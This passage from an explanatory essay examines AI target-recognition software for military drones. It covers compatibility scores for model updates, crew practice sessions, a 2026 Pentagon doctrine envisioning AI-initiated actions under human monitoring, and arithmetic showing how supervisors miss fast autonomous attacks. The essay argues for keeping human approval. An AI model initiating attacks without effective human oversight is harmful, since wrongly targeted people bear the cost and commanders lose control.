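One objection is that human experts change their minds too, and doctors don't always know the reasons for the revised guidelines they follow. Hatherley replies that a colleague can explain a new opinion, while a small update can greatly change a model's answers for reasons nobody can examine. A single model can also affect far more decisions than one expert. The reply applies fully to a retrained neural network, whose developers may not know why it now confuses a bus with a truck, but less to threat libraries, whose users receive messages about known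 weaknesses.

Developers can try to make updates less disruptive. Bansal and colleagues proposed a compatibility score,

C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right).

In the earlier retesting example, the old version got 9,600 pictures right and the new one got 100 of those wrong, so the score is 9,500/9,600, or about 99 percent. Striped trucks that the old version missed don't count against the score, so an update can learn to recognize them and still be highly compatible. Like overall accuracy, though, the score doesn't show whether the new errors all involve the same type of vehicle.

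Developers could also issue a short note with each version, listing what has improved and what has got worse. Hatherley doubts that this is practical if updates arrive every other day, and warns that the notes could overload users. If software explained the differences between versions, its explanations would only approximate the real causes and might make users overconfident.

A brief practice session may be more useful to a drone crew than a written explanation. Twenty pictures that the old and new versions of the software label differently would quickly show the crew where to look more closely. Someone has to prepare such sessions. *Beyond Targeting*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, recommends teams at the major military commands to help develop and evaluate AI software. It cites as a model the 18th Airborne Corps, where operators work alongside software engineers,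 so the engineers can learn directly from users which changes cause confusion.

### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its doctrine for choosing targets. The document is unclassified but not public, so its wording is known mainly from a Bloomberg report that NDTV republished. The doctrine describes current practice as human in the loop, meaning a person initiates actions. A new chapter describes a future with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", known as human on the loop. It also says future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

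The published quotations don't specify which actions the AI would initiate. Letting software send a drone to photograph a suspicious truck is very different from letting it fire a missile. The chapter describes a possible future and does not authorize a new weapon. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions," but did not say which decisions count as critical.

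The doctrine's main argument for giving AI more initiative is speed. If an opponent's software can find and attack a target within seconds, a force that waits for human approval may lose its own weapons first. Under the doctrine, AI would also compare data from several sources to confirm the information about a target. This could improve on human review when a person has time to consult only one source.

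Supporters of attacks without human approval can also argue that jamming cuts the radio link to the operator, but an operator can often approve a target before losing contact. The computer on a Ukrainian drone, for example, can follow a truck by itself once the operator has marked it. The argument is more convincing for a drone that has to search where it has no link, because the operator can't see the targets it finds or approve them.

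An outdated recognizer is a good reason to be cautious about letting software attack without human approval. In the earlier example, the software flags 9 other vehicles, and a reviewer in the loop wrongly approves about 0.5 vehicles on average. If the software instead attacks by itself and a person on the loop stops half of the wrong attacks, it attacks 4.5 of the 9, or 90 of 180 with the lower threshold. Even stopping half may be difficult. If an operator supervises five drones and glances at each screen every 25 seconds, an attack that takes 10 seconds from selection to impact will fall between glances 60 percent of the time.

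The doctrine recognizes part of this danger. It warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight, keeps commanders responsible for the results and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not provide any. It also contains new material on preventing civilian harm. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) confirms that the service added civilian-harm requirements to its own targeting doctrine on May 1, when it also adopted changes from the joint doctrine. But by then the Pentagon had cut the staff for this work by roughly 90 percent, so it is unclear who will carry out the requirements.

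Retired Air Force Lieutenant General David Deptula told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that the critical distinction is between AI that supports an attack and AI that controls it. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 were less confident in that distinction and warned that human approval may not ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The experiments on over-reliance support their warning. A person who approves a target every 45 seconds may add little judgment of their own, even though they are formally in the loop.

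Feldman and colleagues predicted in 2019 that success would gradually reduce the human role, first to supervising the system and then to only being able to switch it off. Commanders could limit this by making the human role depend on how well the recognizer is performing. A system could act under supervision against incoming missiles, where few civilians are at risk and there is little time to respond, while attacks on road vehicles would require approval. If the random samples of unflagged vehicles or the false-alarm counts showed that an adversary had changed its equipment, any system operating under supervision would again need a person to approve each attack until an update passed its tests. A drone without a radio link could not make that switch in flight, so its unit would have to keep it on the ground or send it only against targets a person had already selected.
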